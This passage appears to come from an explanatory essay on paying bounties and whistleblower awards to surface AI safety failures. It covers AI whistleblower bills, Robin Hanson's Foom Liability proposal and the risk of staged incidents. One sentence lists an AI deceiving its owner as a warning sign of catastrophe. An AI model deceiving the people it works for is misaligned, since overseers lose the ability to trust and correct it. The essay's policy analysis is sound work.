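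Little direct evidence shows how often people delay reporting to get a larger reward. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers in fraud cases against drug companies for a 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 said they had first tried to get the problem fixed within the company, which someone waiting for a larger reward would not do. But people rarely admit to waiting for money, and a sample this small can't rule it out.

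A share of the penalties would be a poor reward for warning about an AI accident. If an engineer's report of a broken safeguard prevents any harm, the government might collect no penalties, leaving the engineer with nothing, whereas reporting the same fault after a disaster could earn the engineer millions.

Recent AI laws and bills mostly protect whistleblowers without paying them. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. One exception is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from the same year, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines for illegal exports of AI chips. It wouldn't pay an engineer for reporting a broken safeguard.

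An employee might still qualify for an SEC award if an AI company misled its investors about an incident. The award would depend on the penalty for misleading investors, which might have little to do with how dangerous the incident was.

### Hanson's bounties and multiplied damages

Robin Hanson, who studied market sabotage, has proposed using bounties to enforce the law much more widely. Private investigators would compete to prove violations in court, and whoever succeeded would collect a bounty. Everyone would carry insurance to pay their fines, so insurers would have a reason to prevent their customers from breaking the law.

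In the 1690s, England's Parliament offered £40 for convicting a highway robber. In 1754 a constable exposed a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel that had lured young men into robbing one of its own members, then testified against them for the reward. A bounty hunter could similarly persuade an employee at an AI company to break a safety rule, then report the violation for the bounty. Refusing to pay anyone who had encouraged the violation would help, but only if a court discovered the encouragement.

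In a 2023 post called *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposes making AI developers owe more than the harm done when a small accident resembles the early stages of a catastrophe. He would add a fixed sum to the harm, then multiply the total by a constant for each warning sign, from a list of eight, that contributed to the accident. One such sign is an AI deceiving its owner. If the fixed sum and the harm were $1 million each, the constant were 2 and four warning signs contributed, the developer would owe 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × $2 million, or $32 million.

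This would give developers a strong reason to prevent minor accidents of the most worrying kinds. But if the whole amount went to a victim who had lost $1 million, the victim would gain $31 million, and people might try to become victims. A court could prevent this by compensating victims only for what they had lost and giving the rest to the government. Developers would also have more reason to hide accidents, so the system would need someone willing to report them.

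### What makes a bounty safe

A bounty for demonstrating a failure in a test setting is the safest kind, because the claimant can earn the full reward without anything going wrong outside the test. The amount should not depend on how much harm the flaw has already done, so a fixed sum works well. Only the first report earns the bounty, so waiting can only reduce the claimant's expected reward. If there is a 2% chance each week that someone else will report a flaw with a $35,000 bounty, each week of delay costs the claimant about $700 in expected reward.

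Anthropic's sliding scale is nearly as safe as a fixed sum because it pays nothing extra if someone uses a jailbreak to hurt people. It pays more for a jailbreak that reveals more in a test, which encourages researchers to look for the most serious weaknesses.

An incident that a developer has hidden is harder to cover with a bounty, because it has already happened and usually only an employee can report it. An employee who might lose a $400,000 job would want a large reward. But in the earlier example of a staged safety incident, causing one became profitable once the payout reached about $164,000, if the chance of getting caught was one in fifty. A $200,000 reward could therefore tempt someone to cause an incident and have a colleague report it.

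A government could avoid rewarding engineers who stage incidents by paying a fixed bounty only when the developer fails to report an incident by the legal deadline. An engineer who staged one would then collect nothing unless the company also broke the law by not reporting it in time.
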